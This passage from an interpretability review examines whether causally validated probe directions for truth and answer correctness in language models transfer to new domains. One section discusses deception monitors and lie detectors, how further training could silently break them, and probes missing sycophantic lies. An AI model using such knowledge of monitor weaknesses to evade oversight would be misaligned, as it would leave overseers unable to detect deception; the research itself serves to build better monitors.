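A direction might also fail to steer because recognising a wrong answer and producing the right one are different tasks. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tested this on a model with 3 million parameters, trained to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on some of six given numbers. The model can abandon a line of calculation and go back. Probes predicted whether its final answer would be correct, with AUROC rising to about 0.94 by the end of a solution. At attention heads, the directions stayed similar from one point in the solution to the next.

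Steering along these directions gave no consistent improvement. In one of the best cases, steering with the difference-of-means direction corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 4 correct answers wrong. Nwadike and colleagues also optimised a vector directly to make correct answers more likely, but it did not reliably help when the model generated new solutions. Choosing directions for how well they classify therefore can't be the only reason steering failed. Adding any fixed vector may be a poor way to improve this kind of reasoning. Steering did change the length of the solutions and how often the model backtracked.

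*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) similarly found that pushing along one direction controlled whether a model began to refuse a question, but pushing along a correctness direction had no comparable effect. The few answers that changed were mostly the same borderline cases, and the effects depended on the size of the push rather than its sign. Nothing suggested that the push had given the model knowledge it lacked.

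A direction that detects well can also steer the model the wrong way. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a difference-of-means direction perfectly separated questions about invented people and things from questions about real ones, but steering along it made the model refuse fewer questions and invent more answers. The direction seems to have reflected differences in how the prompts were written, which would help it detect the invented names in that dataset but might not help it detect others.

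### Does a monitor need a direction that the model uses?

Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be enough for monitoring, even if changing a model's behaviour requires specific ones. On this view, a monitor's score only has to follow the truth. A lie detector is useful when it disagrees with the model's answer, so a weak link to that answer may even be an advantage. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes such a case, in which the evidence in a prompt contradicts common sense. A direction in the activations still indicated the answer the evidence supported, while the model's yes-or-no reply often did not. The direction could not be used to flip the reply, but monitoring would not require that.

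Choosing a direction by its steering effect would have favoured the ally-fitted direction at the deeper layers in Jayabahu's game, even though that direction ranks the truth in reverse when the model lies. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which describes a monitor for AI agents' tool use, judges the monitor by how well its readings match the labels. It treats the results of ablating the monitor's features as evidence about how the monitor works, not about what causes the agent's behaviour.

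Requiring a causal link is meant to guard against the familiar risk that a probe has found a coincidence, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, raises. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that reading and steering together are a stricter test than either alone.

For monitoring, this argument is strongest when the model changes. Further training could break a monitor by altering a feature that has no effect on the output, and people might not notice because the model's answers could stay the same. *Decodability is Not Causality* found features that only the probe relied on, and ablating them changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. A feature that the model's answers depend on may be harder to alter unnoticed.

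Probes can fail after further training. Jayabahu cites a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which the probes' average AUROC outside the training domain fell to 0.376 across four models, although the training never targeted the probes. But that average doesn't separate directions that affected the models' outputs from directions that didn't, so it can't show whether directions chosen by a causal test would have lasted longer.

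The two positions also differ over what a monitor is for. Suppose a model's activations contain the correct answer, but the model doesn't use it and makes an honest mistake. A probe that detects the correct answer could rightly flag the model's statement as false, but that wouldn't make the statement a lie. To show deception, researchers would need evidence that the model was using the correct answer when it chose to say something else, and interventions can help provide that evidence. A monitor for false statements only needs to score them correctly, which researchers can check directly if they have labelled examples from the new domain. A causal test would therefore be most useful when they have none.

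## Predicting a model's errors from causally located features

Huang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that causally located features still work on new data. They predict whether a language model's answer is right on tasks with known solutions. Knowing the solutions lets them find where the model carries out the steps, then check whether it still does so when the prompt changes.

### Finding the steps of a solution

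Take the price task described earlier, with bounds of, say, $5 and $10. The researchers start from a high-level causal model, which is a short description of steps that would solve the task. This one has two intermediate variables, and the answer is "yes" only if both are true:

- **L:** the price is above the lower bound.
- **U:** the price is below the upper bound.

Huang and colleagues took their high-level models from earlier interpretability research. They then used distributed alignment search to find where Llama-3-8B-Instruct holds each variable in those models, training the search only on prompts that Llama answers correctly. For example, the base prompt might be about a $3 item and the source prompt about a $7 item, both with bounds of $5 and $10.

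1. In the base prompt, L is false and U is true, so the answer is "no". In the source prompt, both are true and the answer is "yes".
2. If the base prompt had the source's value of L, both its variables would be true. The high-level model therefore predicts "yes".
3. The search adjusts the subspace it swaps until the network's answers match such predictions as often as possible over 10,000 pairs.

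For this task, the best sites were at the whole-number part of the item's price, in layers 8 to 10 for L and 11 to 12 for U. When L was false, the network seemed to answer "no" without checking U.

### Two ways to predict an error

Counterfactual simulation checks whether a new prompt's activations still contain usable values of these variables. Suppose a new prompt has lira signs instead of dollar signs and the model answers "yes". If the model reached that answer in the usual way, L must be true in its activations. The researchers copy the L component into several dollar prompts that the model answers correctly, such as the one about the $3 item, where the answer should now change to "yes". They do the same for U. The score is the fraction of dollar prompts on which the model then gives the expected answer, and a higher score means its answer to the lira prompt is more likely to be right.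 To use invented figures, 14 expected answers out of 16 would give a score of 0.88, and 5 would give 0.31.

Everything else in the activation also affects the answer. Averaging over many dollar prompts that differ in those other respects isolates how strongly the variable itself determines the output.

Instead of using swaps, value probing trains a linear classifier to predict a variable's value from the located subspace, again using only prompts that the model answers correctly. A new prompt's score is the probability that the classifier gives to the more likely value, so an activation near the boundary between "true" and "false" gets a low score.

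Unlike an ordinary correctness probe, neither method needs examples of wrong answers for training. Counterfactual simulation takes a lot of compute, though, because every prediction requires a separate run for each dollar prompt.

Value probing measures how clearly a variable takes one of its values, not whether that value is right. The same is true of counterfactual simulation when researchers infer the expected value from the model's own answer. A model that misread $16 as $6 and then compared amounts cleanly could score high on a wrong answer.

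### Five tasks and ten shifts

The other four tasks were to pick the name that appears only once in a sentence about two people, to name the country a city is in, to answer MMLU questions, and to follow an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. For each task, Huang and colleagues made two changes that left the solution the same but lowered the model's accuracy. For example, rephrasing the name task reduced it from 98% to 71%. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

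Counterfactual simulation was the best predictor on 8 of the 10 shifts, and it improved average AUROC by 13.84% over the earlier methods, which were the model's own confidence and probes trained on right and wrong answers. When lira signs replaced dollar signs, the AUROC of a probe at the last token of the prompt fell from 0.955 to 0.627, while that of counterfactual simulation fell from 0.907 to 0.856.

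Counterfactual simulation also predicted errors well when the model was less accurate. In the city task, the prompt began with two example cities from a single country. The model was right 89% of the time when the examples came from Vietnam and 72% when they came from Suriname. The AUROC of the model's confidence was 0.90 with the Vietnamese examples and 0.69 with the Surinamese ones, while that of counterfactual simulation was 0.93 with both.

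### The same probe at different sites

Counterfactual simulation differs from an ordinary probe both in where it looks and in what it does there, so its advantage can't be put down to causal features alone. A cleaner comparison applies the same correctness probe at three kinds of site: where the causal variables are, at the last token of the prompt, and at background variables, which are parts of the input that don't matter to the solution. These are the averages over the five tasks and ten shifts:

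| Site | AUROC, original prompts | AUROC, changed prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal variables | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Last prompt token | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Background variables | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

The background probe lost least, but it had little to lose. The other two started close together, so they make a fairer comparison. Their results differ on six of the ten shifts:

| Task and change | Original prompts: last token | Original prompts: causal | Changed prompts: last token | Changed prompts: causal |
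|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, lira signs | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| Prices, typos | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.840 | 0.862 |
| Names, Chinese names | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.607 | 0.806 |
| Names, rephrased | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.444 | 0.665 |
| Cities, translated template | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.808 | 0.910 |
| Cities, different examples | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.858 | 0.917 |

The price and city tasks come very close to the comparison we need, because the model, labels and type of probe are the same and the two probes have the same AUROC on the original prompts. The probe at the causal site did better on all four shifts, by 0.02 to 0.10. The gains on the name task are larger, but the causal probe was already ahead on that task's original prompts.

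On the multiple-choice and Harry Potter tasks, the two probes never differ by more than 0.002. The causal site for both tasks was the last prompt token, so both probes read from the same place. Those four shifts are therefore not evidence for or against causal sites.

The near-identical scores also suggest that the "causal" probe used the whole activation at its site. A probe that used only the subspace that distributed alignment search found should have scored differently from one that used the full activation. The result therefore supports using interventions to choose a site, but it doesn't show that a causal direction at that site would transfer better than any other direction there.

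The causal probe did not always outperform the background probe. On the rephrased name prompts, its AUROC was 0.665, against 0.749 for the background probe. The comparison also favoured causal features, because Huang and colleagues created many of the shifts by changing the background while keeping the solution the same. A shift that changed how the model solves the task would be a harder test.

### Stronger causal effects and better prediction

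Huang and colleagues also compared interchange accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted answer, with how well features at different sites predicted whether the model would answer correctly. Features with higher interchange accuracy generally had higher AUROC, but this relationship did not hold as interchange accuracy approached 1. One exception is the early-layer features mentioned earlier, which had strong effects but predicted poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. When two features have similar interchange accuracy, the researchers suggest choosing the one that predicts better, so a causal test alone is not enough to choose between them.

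The researchers measured this relationship between causal effect and AUROC on the original prompts, not between causal effect and the drop in AUROC on new data. Badly located subspaces could produce it by having both small causal effects and low AUROC.

Their maps of individual sites are more relevant. Probes at many layers and tokens could predict correct answers on the original prompts, but only a few still worked on the changed prompts. Those few were at the sites where interventions affected the answer. However, this match is judged by eye, and the maps don't compare sites with equal AUROC.

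### From price tags to truth

These methods predict whether a model's answers are correct rather than whether statements are true, and they require knowing the steps for solving the task. No comparable list of steps exists for deciding whether an arbitrary statement is true, although researchers could use a simple chain in which the statement leads to an internal verdict, which leads to the answer.

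Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, used such a chain for computer code. They asked two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, whether a program solves a given problem. They then used distributed alignment search to look for a subspace that carries the verdict, "yes" or "no". They tried to predict both whether the program was correct and whether the model's verdict was correct. The first task is close to what a truth probe does, because "this program is correct" is a statement that can be true or false.

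When the programming language changed, a value probe on the causal subspace best predicted whether Qwen3-Coder's verdict was right. Its AUROC was on average 0.04 higher than that of the best non-causal method. This gain came from the subspace itself, not from the interventions used in counterfactual simulation, so causal localisation did improve a probe here. But the advantage did not carry over consistently to gpt-oss or to a different set of programming problems.

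The gain was also in predicting the model's verdict, not the program's correctness. Predictors of program correctness transferred better between problem sets, but mostly by identifying problems that the model tends to get wrong. They were much worse at telling correct from incorrect programs for the same problem. A truth probe could have the same weakness if it learned which topics the model tends to get wrong instead of which statements are false.

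### When a non-causal signal predicts new behaviour

Causal features are not always needed to predict behaviour on new data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A model could get every training example right either by counting opening and closing parentheses or by checking that they nest properly. Strings such as "))((" reveal which rule a model learned, because the counts match but the nesting is wrong.

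Models with attention heads that responded to nesting errors in familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to new strings. But ablation showed that some of these heads worked against the rule, and the effects of ablation on familiar strings correlated only weakly with the effects on new ones. A truth direction's causal effect in one domain may therefore not persist in another.

Some one-layer models classified new strings by their first symbol, but did not do this on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect the cause was a circuit left over from early in training, which the models had learned to suppress only on familiar data. If so, a causal test on familiar data would miss a feature that controls the answer on new data.

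These experiments compare many tiny models, whereas a truth probe compares statements within one model. The experiments show that a non-causal signal can predict behaviour on new data, but they don't show how often this happens in large language models.

### Hallucination neurons

Researchers have tested several detectors of hallucinations (plausible but false or unsupported answers) both on new domains and by intervention. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons in a model's MLP layers that are more active during hallucinations. They fitted a sparse classifier on answers to TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and it kept fewer than 0.1% of the neurons.

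Averaged over six models, the classifier was 79% accurate on TriviaQA and 71% accurate on biomedical questions. Classifiers using the same number of random neurons were 62% and 58% accurate. The selected neurons remained better on the new questions, but they were already much better on TriviaQA, and this comparison doesn't control for that difference.

Amplifying the selected neurons generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading information, abandon correct answers and obey harmful requests. These effects concern compliance, whereas the classifier detects factual errors. Gao and colleagues also used an intervention to decide how many neurons to keep, but they favoured sets whose suppression left TriviaQA performance high, which is a different criterion from having a large causal effect.

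Later studies found mixed results for both transfer and causal effect:

- **Different fields.** Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested five models on six domains, including law, finance and computer code. Average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Switching off the neurons changed the hallucination rate by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.
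- **Similar question sets.** Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, found that a detector fitted on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.811 there, 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on questions from web searches. But suppressing the neurons lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, when suppressing a cause of hallucination should have raised it. Suppressing random neurons also lowered accuracy, to 48.2%.
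- **Medical questions.** Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, studied four models and four medical datasets. Intervening on the selected neurons had no clear advantage over intervening on random ones. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average AUROC was 0.86 within a dataset and 0.69 across datasets. In PMC-LLaMA-7B, the averages were 0.67 and 0.50.

The neurons in the first study affected outputs and transferred fairly well, while those in the law, finance and code study did neither. This fits the idea that causal validation predicts transfer, but the distance between domains could also explain why only the first set transferred well. The first study tested transfer from one set of factual questions to another, while the second tested it between tasks as different as classifying financial news and finding security flaws in code. The studies also looked at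 how interventions affected different outcomes, compliance in one and factual errors in the other.

The medical results suggest the opposite. None of the four models showed a clear causal effect, yet average transfer ranged from chance in PMC-LLaMA to well above chance in Llama. Something else must explain that range, but comparing different models can't identify it.

### A single direction for unsupported claims

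*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) studies a narrower kind of hallucination, in which a summary makes a claim that its source doesn't support. An "observer" model, which need not be the one that wrote the summary, reads the source and the summary. A linear probe on the observer's residual stream at the final full stop then predicts whether the source supports the last sentence.

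The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.99 on one news dataset and 0.97 on another. The score dropped very little when the probe was fitted on one dataset and tested on the other. The score of a detector based on how many words the summary shares with the article fell from 0.78 to 0.42 in one such test.

O'Neill and colleagues then steered Gemma-2-2B along a probe direction while it summarised articles. A judging model found unsupported claims in 86% of summaries under the strongest push towards hallucination and in 35% under the strongest push away from it. Repetition showed the reverse pattern, appearing in fewer than 5% of summaries under the first push and 84% under the second. The direction therefore partly controls whether the model repeats itself, and repeating text is one way to avoid adding unsupported claims. The passages of unrelated text that the probe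 scored as least like hallucination were also highly repetitive.

The two tests also used different directions. The transfer result came from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, while the steering used a probe from layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B. The same family of models also wrote the false sentences in both news datasets, following the same instructions, so the probe could have transferred by detecting how those sentences were written.

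### Why passing both tests is not enough

Even if both results had come from the same direction and the false sentences had occurred naturally, they would show only that one direction has a causal effect and transfers to new data. To find out whether a causal effect helps predict transfer, researchers also need to know how well directions without a causal effect transfer.

A study that examines only directions with a strong causal effect can't show whether a causal test helps to choose directions that transfer well. If 8 of 10 causal directions transfer well, the test is useful when only 3 of 10 inert directions do, but useless when 8 of 10 inert directions do. The study would report the same 8 successes in both cases. Comparing a causal direction with word overlap or random neurons doesn't solve this, because those detectors are usually less accurate even in the original domain.

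The inert directions would have to match the causal ones in model, training data and original AUROC, but matching ones should not be hard to find. In Vankadaru and colleagues' medical study, probes on 500 random neurons in Llama had an average AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.863 for the best probe. Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of the 22 neurons their classifiers selected in Gemma were strongly correlated with neurons they had left out. Researchers could fit many detectors of similar accuracy from these interchangeable neurons, measure the causal effect of each, and see whether those with larger effects lose less accuracy on new questions.

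## Other predictors of transfer: training data, layer and geometry

Researchers can already improve or predict transfer without changing any activations, by varying the training data, trying different layers and comparing a probe's direction with other directions. A causal test is worth the extra work only if it predicts transfer better than these methods do.

### Varied training data

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), Liu, Chen and colleagues tested how much varied training data alone improves transfer. They gathered 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, each with correct and incorrect answers. They trained probes on 41 and tested them on the other eight, which came from three kinds of task missing from the training data: short-answer questions, summaries and sentence completion. The probes read a small selection of attention heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The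 table gives average accuracy on the eight test datasets.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from other kinds of task | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| Those, plus other datasets of the same kind as the test set | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| All datasets, including the test set's own training examples | 79.1% | 71.6% |

The logistic-regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82.3% accurate on that dataset. Training it on many other tasks instead raised its accuracy on the eight test datasets by about 15 points. The probe trained on many tasks also beat asking the model whether each answer was correct, which was 64.8% accurate. Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800.

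Difference of means usually steers better than logistic regression, and it also did better on unfamiliar tasks in all three models Liu and colleagues tested, by 5 points in Mistral-7B. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, logistic regression gained much more than difference of means did from seeing examples of the test set, probably because it picked up regularities peculiar to that set. This pattern is what we would expect if interventional validation predicts transfer, but Liu and colleagues did not measure how strongly these directions steer. GPT-4 wrote the false answers for many of the datasets, so some of the transfer may come from recognising its style.

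*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* offers weaker evidence that varied training data helps. Its probes for correct answers, when trained on six question sets and tested on a seventh, had substantially lower AUROC than a probe trained on the seventh, whichever set was left out. No weighted sum of probes trained separately on the six sets matched that probe either, and a larger non-linear classifier did no better than a linear one. The two studies may disagree because six datasets offer much less variety than 41, or because judging a supplied answer differs from predicting the model's own mistakes.

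The jointly trained probe of Ying and colleagues is limited evidence that varied training data improves transfer. It detected sycophantic lies that probes for ordinary truth missed, but its training data included lies of that kind. The result therefore doesn't show that training on other kinds of falsehood would have found a shared direction without examples of sycophancy. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most varied data possible, but warn that the probe may still miss new kinds of deception.

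### Depth, difficulty and instructions

Probes from different layers can have similar in-domain AUROC but transfer very differently. For example, Poulis and colleagues found that early-layer probes reverse on negated sentences. To explain this, they measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lies along the general truth direction from "Truth is Universal" and how much lies along that paper's other direction, which reverses for negated statements.

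At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more. "Truth is Universal" analysed layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues think its two-dimensional picture describes a temporary stage in the model's processing.

Harder statements cause a different kind of failure. One task uses sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." If the list has only two cities, a model can check each one without really counting, and a probe fitted on two-city lists classifies them almost perfectly. On five-city lists, that probe's AUROC was 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe fitted on five-city lists. Even when probes are fitted and tested on lists of the same length, the score drops once the list has three cities.

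Truth directions for arithmetic appear later in the network and also transfer poorly to harder cases. A probe fitted on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. Under one of the prompts, even a probe fitted on three-operation equations scored only 0.59 on them, so part of this loss comes from there being little linear signal, not from the choice of direction. A comparison of truth directions should also report the score of a probe fitted on the new domain, so that readers don't mistake a limit of the model for a flaw in the directions.

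Probes may transfer better from hard tasks to easy ones. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that probes trained on complex programming problems transferred well to easier ones.

Prompt instructions also affect transfer. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple factual statements, the truth directions found with this instruction were almost at right angles to those found without it. At layer 25, the instruction raised the average AUROC on simple factual statements from 0.96 to 1.0 for probes fitted on one-operation equations. Probes fitted on two-operation equations transferred weakly without the instruction but reached 0.96 with it. Transfer to the counting tasks remained poor even with the instruction.

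Two controls narrow down the cause. Replacing the question with meaningless words did not improve transfer in the same way. Asking the question but leaving out "Answer:" gave directions much like those without any instruction. At "Answer:", the model is about to answer, so the probe may be detecting that answer. If so, moving closer to the output helped transfer here, which fits the argument for causal validation. But Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the model's outputs, and detecting the model's answer would help only where that answer is right.

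### Would patching pick the layers that transfer?

Poulis and colleagues measured transfer at every layer but did no patching. Marks and Tegmark used patching to choose layer 15 of 40 in LLaMA-2-13B, 38% of the way through. Poulis and colleagues found reversed rankings no later than layer 10 of 32, or 31%. Choosing a layer by patching might therefore have avoided the reversed rankings, though the two models could differ in where the change happens.

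Patching may not always identify sites where probes transfer well. Suppose an early layer stores whether the city and country in a statement match, and later layers combine this with the word "not" to produce the model's true-or-false answer. Copying the stored match from one statement to another would change the answer, so patching would mark the site as important. But a probe there would detect the match, which is the opposite of truth for negated statements.

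A swap between an affirmative and a negated statement could reveal that a probe's direction tracks whether the city and country match, rather than whether the statement is true. For example, a researcher could replace the component along that direction in "Paris is not in Spain" with the one from "Rome is in Italy". Both statements are true, so if the direction carries truth, the model's answer should stay the same. If it carries the match, the model should treat Paris and Spain as matching and change its answer to "false".

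Campos and colleagues provide more direct evidence about layers. They located a six-dimensional subspace for the model's verdict on a program at each of several layers, then tested a probe on each subspace in new programming languages. In gpt-oss-20b, the most causal layers were the wrong ones to choose:

| Layers of gpt-oss-20b | Interchange accuracy | AUROC in new languages |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 13 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.56–0.68 |
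| 17 to 21 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.52–0.58 |

At layers 17 to 21, swapping the subspace almost always produced the intended verdict, yet a probe on that subspace did no better than one on a random subspace of the same size. Perhaps the verdict is already fixed as "yes" or "no" by these layers, and the subspace no longer reflects how uncertain it was. In Qwen3-Coder, however, layers with an interchange accuracy of 0.95 were still useful. Because interchange accuracy alone did not distinguish the two cases, Campos and colleagues chose layers by how well probes predicted held-out examples in the original language.

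Speech-recognition models give mixed evidence on whether the layers where probes are most accurate are also the best for steering. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared each layer's probe accuracy with the benefit of steering at that layer. The rank correlation was about zero in one set-up and 0.64 in another. Changing layers doesn't make the best direction for detection match the best one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths in each of three models. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the directions that steered best were at least as close to the difference-of-means direction as those that detected best.

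Researchers with labels from several domains can instead choose a layer by testing how well probes transfer among those domains, as Ying and colleagues did. This measures transfer directly, but their probes transferred well among ordinary kinds of truth and still failed on sycophantic lies.

### Comparing directions on the new data

"The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks" found only a moderate correlation of 0.59 (R² = 0.35) between the plain cosine of two probes' directions and how close one probe came, in the other's domain, to the performance of that domain's own probe. The plain cosine treats all coordinates alike, including those that hardly affect the scores because the activations hardly vary along them.

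Ying and colleagues weight the comparison by the covariance Σ of the activations in the new domain. For a candidate direction u and a direction v fitted on the new domain, the covariance-weighted cosine is

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

The covariance-weighted cosine between two probe directions is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. Suppose the new activations have a variance of 4 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second, with no correlation between them. The directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a plain cosine of −0.92, so by that measure they are almost opposite. Their covariance-weighted cosine is 3.75/4.25, or about 0.88, because nearly all the variation in both scores comes from the first coordinate, where the directions agree.

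Across pairs of truth datasets, Mahalanobis cosine similarity predicted AUROC on new data with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for plain cosine similarity. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) extended the test to other models, other layers, gender classification and general language tasks. The Mahalanobis version's R² stayed above 0.93 in all eight conditions, while the plain version's ranged from 0.06 to 0.72.

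They also prove why the fit is so close. Both measures depend on d′, the class separation along the candidate direction, here measured on the new data and negative if false statements score higher. For normally distributed scores, d′ determines AUROC by the formula given earlier. If the classes are equally large and v is the best separating direction and separates them very widely, the covariance-weighted cosine is approximately d′/√(4 + d′²):

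| d′ | Covariance-weighted cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.998 |

AUROC and the cosine both flatten as d′ grows, so the relationship between them is nearly linear, with AUROC close to 0.5 + 0.56 times the cosine. The high R² is therefore mostly a mathematical consequence of measuring the same separation twice, and would hold for concepts other than truth. It also depends on a good reference direction, and fell to 0.79 when the researchers used difference of means for the probes on the new data.

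The covariance-weighted cosine explains why a probe transferred or failed, but it can't predict transfer before labels from the new domain exist, because computing it requires a probe fitted on those labels. Anyone who has the labels can score the candidate probe on them directly.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest obtaining the reference direction without labels, for example by contrast-consistent search. This is risky for truth, because Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes mostly sorted sentences by whether they contained a negation. One could also compare several probes from known domains on unlabelled text from the new domain. Baek and colleagues relate such agreement between classifiers to their accuracy. But probes can agree and all be wrong. For example, early-layer probes fitted on affirmative sentences about different topics might make the same mistakes on negated sentences.

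Representing activations differently can also improve transfer without target labels. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation relative to a set of anchor examples from the original dataset. When trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another, its probes for correct answers had an AUROC of 75.3 out of 100, against 63.0 for standard probes. On a second task, predicting a safety filter's labels, the anchors made almost no difference (77.9 against 78.3).

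### What each method requires

| Method | Labels from the new domain | Access to the model | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied training data | None | Read activations | One run per statement |
| Testing transfer among known domains | None | Read activations | One run per statement, plus a probe for each layer and domain |
| Covariance-weighted cosine | Enough to fit a probe | Read activations | One run per statement |
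| Steering | None | Change activations | One run per statement, strength and sign, for each direction |
| Distributed alignment search | None | Change activations and compute gradients | Several GPU hours per layer for Campos and colleagues |

With 1,000 statements, a researcher can save the activations at every layer in 1,000 runs, then fit any number of probes to them. Steering with five strengths and both signs takes 10,000 runs for each direction at each layer. These runs are short when the model gives a one-word verdict, so computation is rarely a good reason to skip the steering test. Choosing where to steer, how strongly, and which output to measure is harder, because each choice can change which direction looks more causal.

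Counterfactual simulation also takes more compute to use than a probe. Campos and colleagues needed 16 extra runs for each program they scored with it, but none when they used a probe on the same subspace.

A causal test needs no labels from the new domain, but neither does training on varied data or testing transfer between known domains. Labelling even a small sample from the new domain is a strong alternative. With 50 true and 50 false statements, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.04, which is too imprecise to rank two good probes but precise enough to detect a probe that performs at chance or is inverted.

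### Causal effect alongside the other predictors

No published study appears to compare causal effect, training data, layer and geometry together, though some combine two or three of them. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts probes during training to directions that strongly affect later layers. The restriction improved steering substantially, while median accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Testing restricted and ordinary probes on new domains would directly show whether the restriction also helps transfer.

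Sadeghi and Becker looked at transfer between models instead of domains. They used unlabelled neutral text to fit a linear map from one model's activations to another's, then used the map to transfer directions. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC. In 11 of 12 pairs of models, difference of means kept a smaller share of its steering effect, but nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance.

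Campos and colleagues come closest to the full comparison, because they varied the layer and the data and measured interchange accuracy as well as transfer. In Qwen3-Coder, an ordinary probe and a probe on the causal subspace had almost the same average AUROC in the language used for training, 0.761 and 0.758. In new languages, the ordinary probe fell to 0.668 and the causal one only to 0.728. This looks like the matched comparison that most studies lack, but the averages hide unequal starting points:

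| Trained on | Same language: ordinary | Same language: causal | New languages: ordinary | New languages: causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| C++ | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Java | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Only the Java probes performed about equally well on the language they were trained on. In new languages, the causal Java probe's advantage was about 0.02, no more than the variation between runs of the same experiment on different machines. The C++ result is more persuasive, since the ordinary probe did much better than the causal probe on C++ but much worse on new languages. Random subspaces of the same size transferred worse than the causal one, so its advantage didn't come merely from using fewer dimensions.

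The advantage disappeared when Campos and colleagues compared programs written for the same problem. In that comparison, the ordinary probe and both causal methods distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones in new languages with an AUROC of about 0.62. The causal subspace had mainly helped to identify problems on which the model's verdicts were unreliable, and a measure of problem difficulty might also do this.
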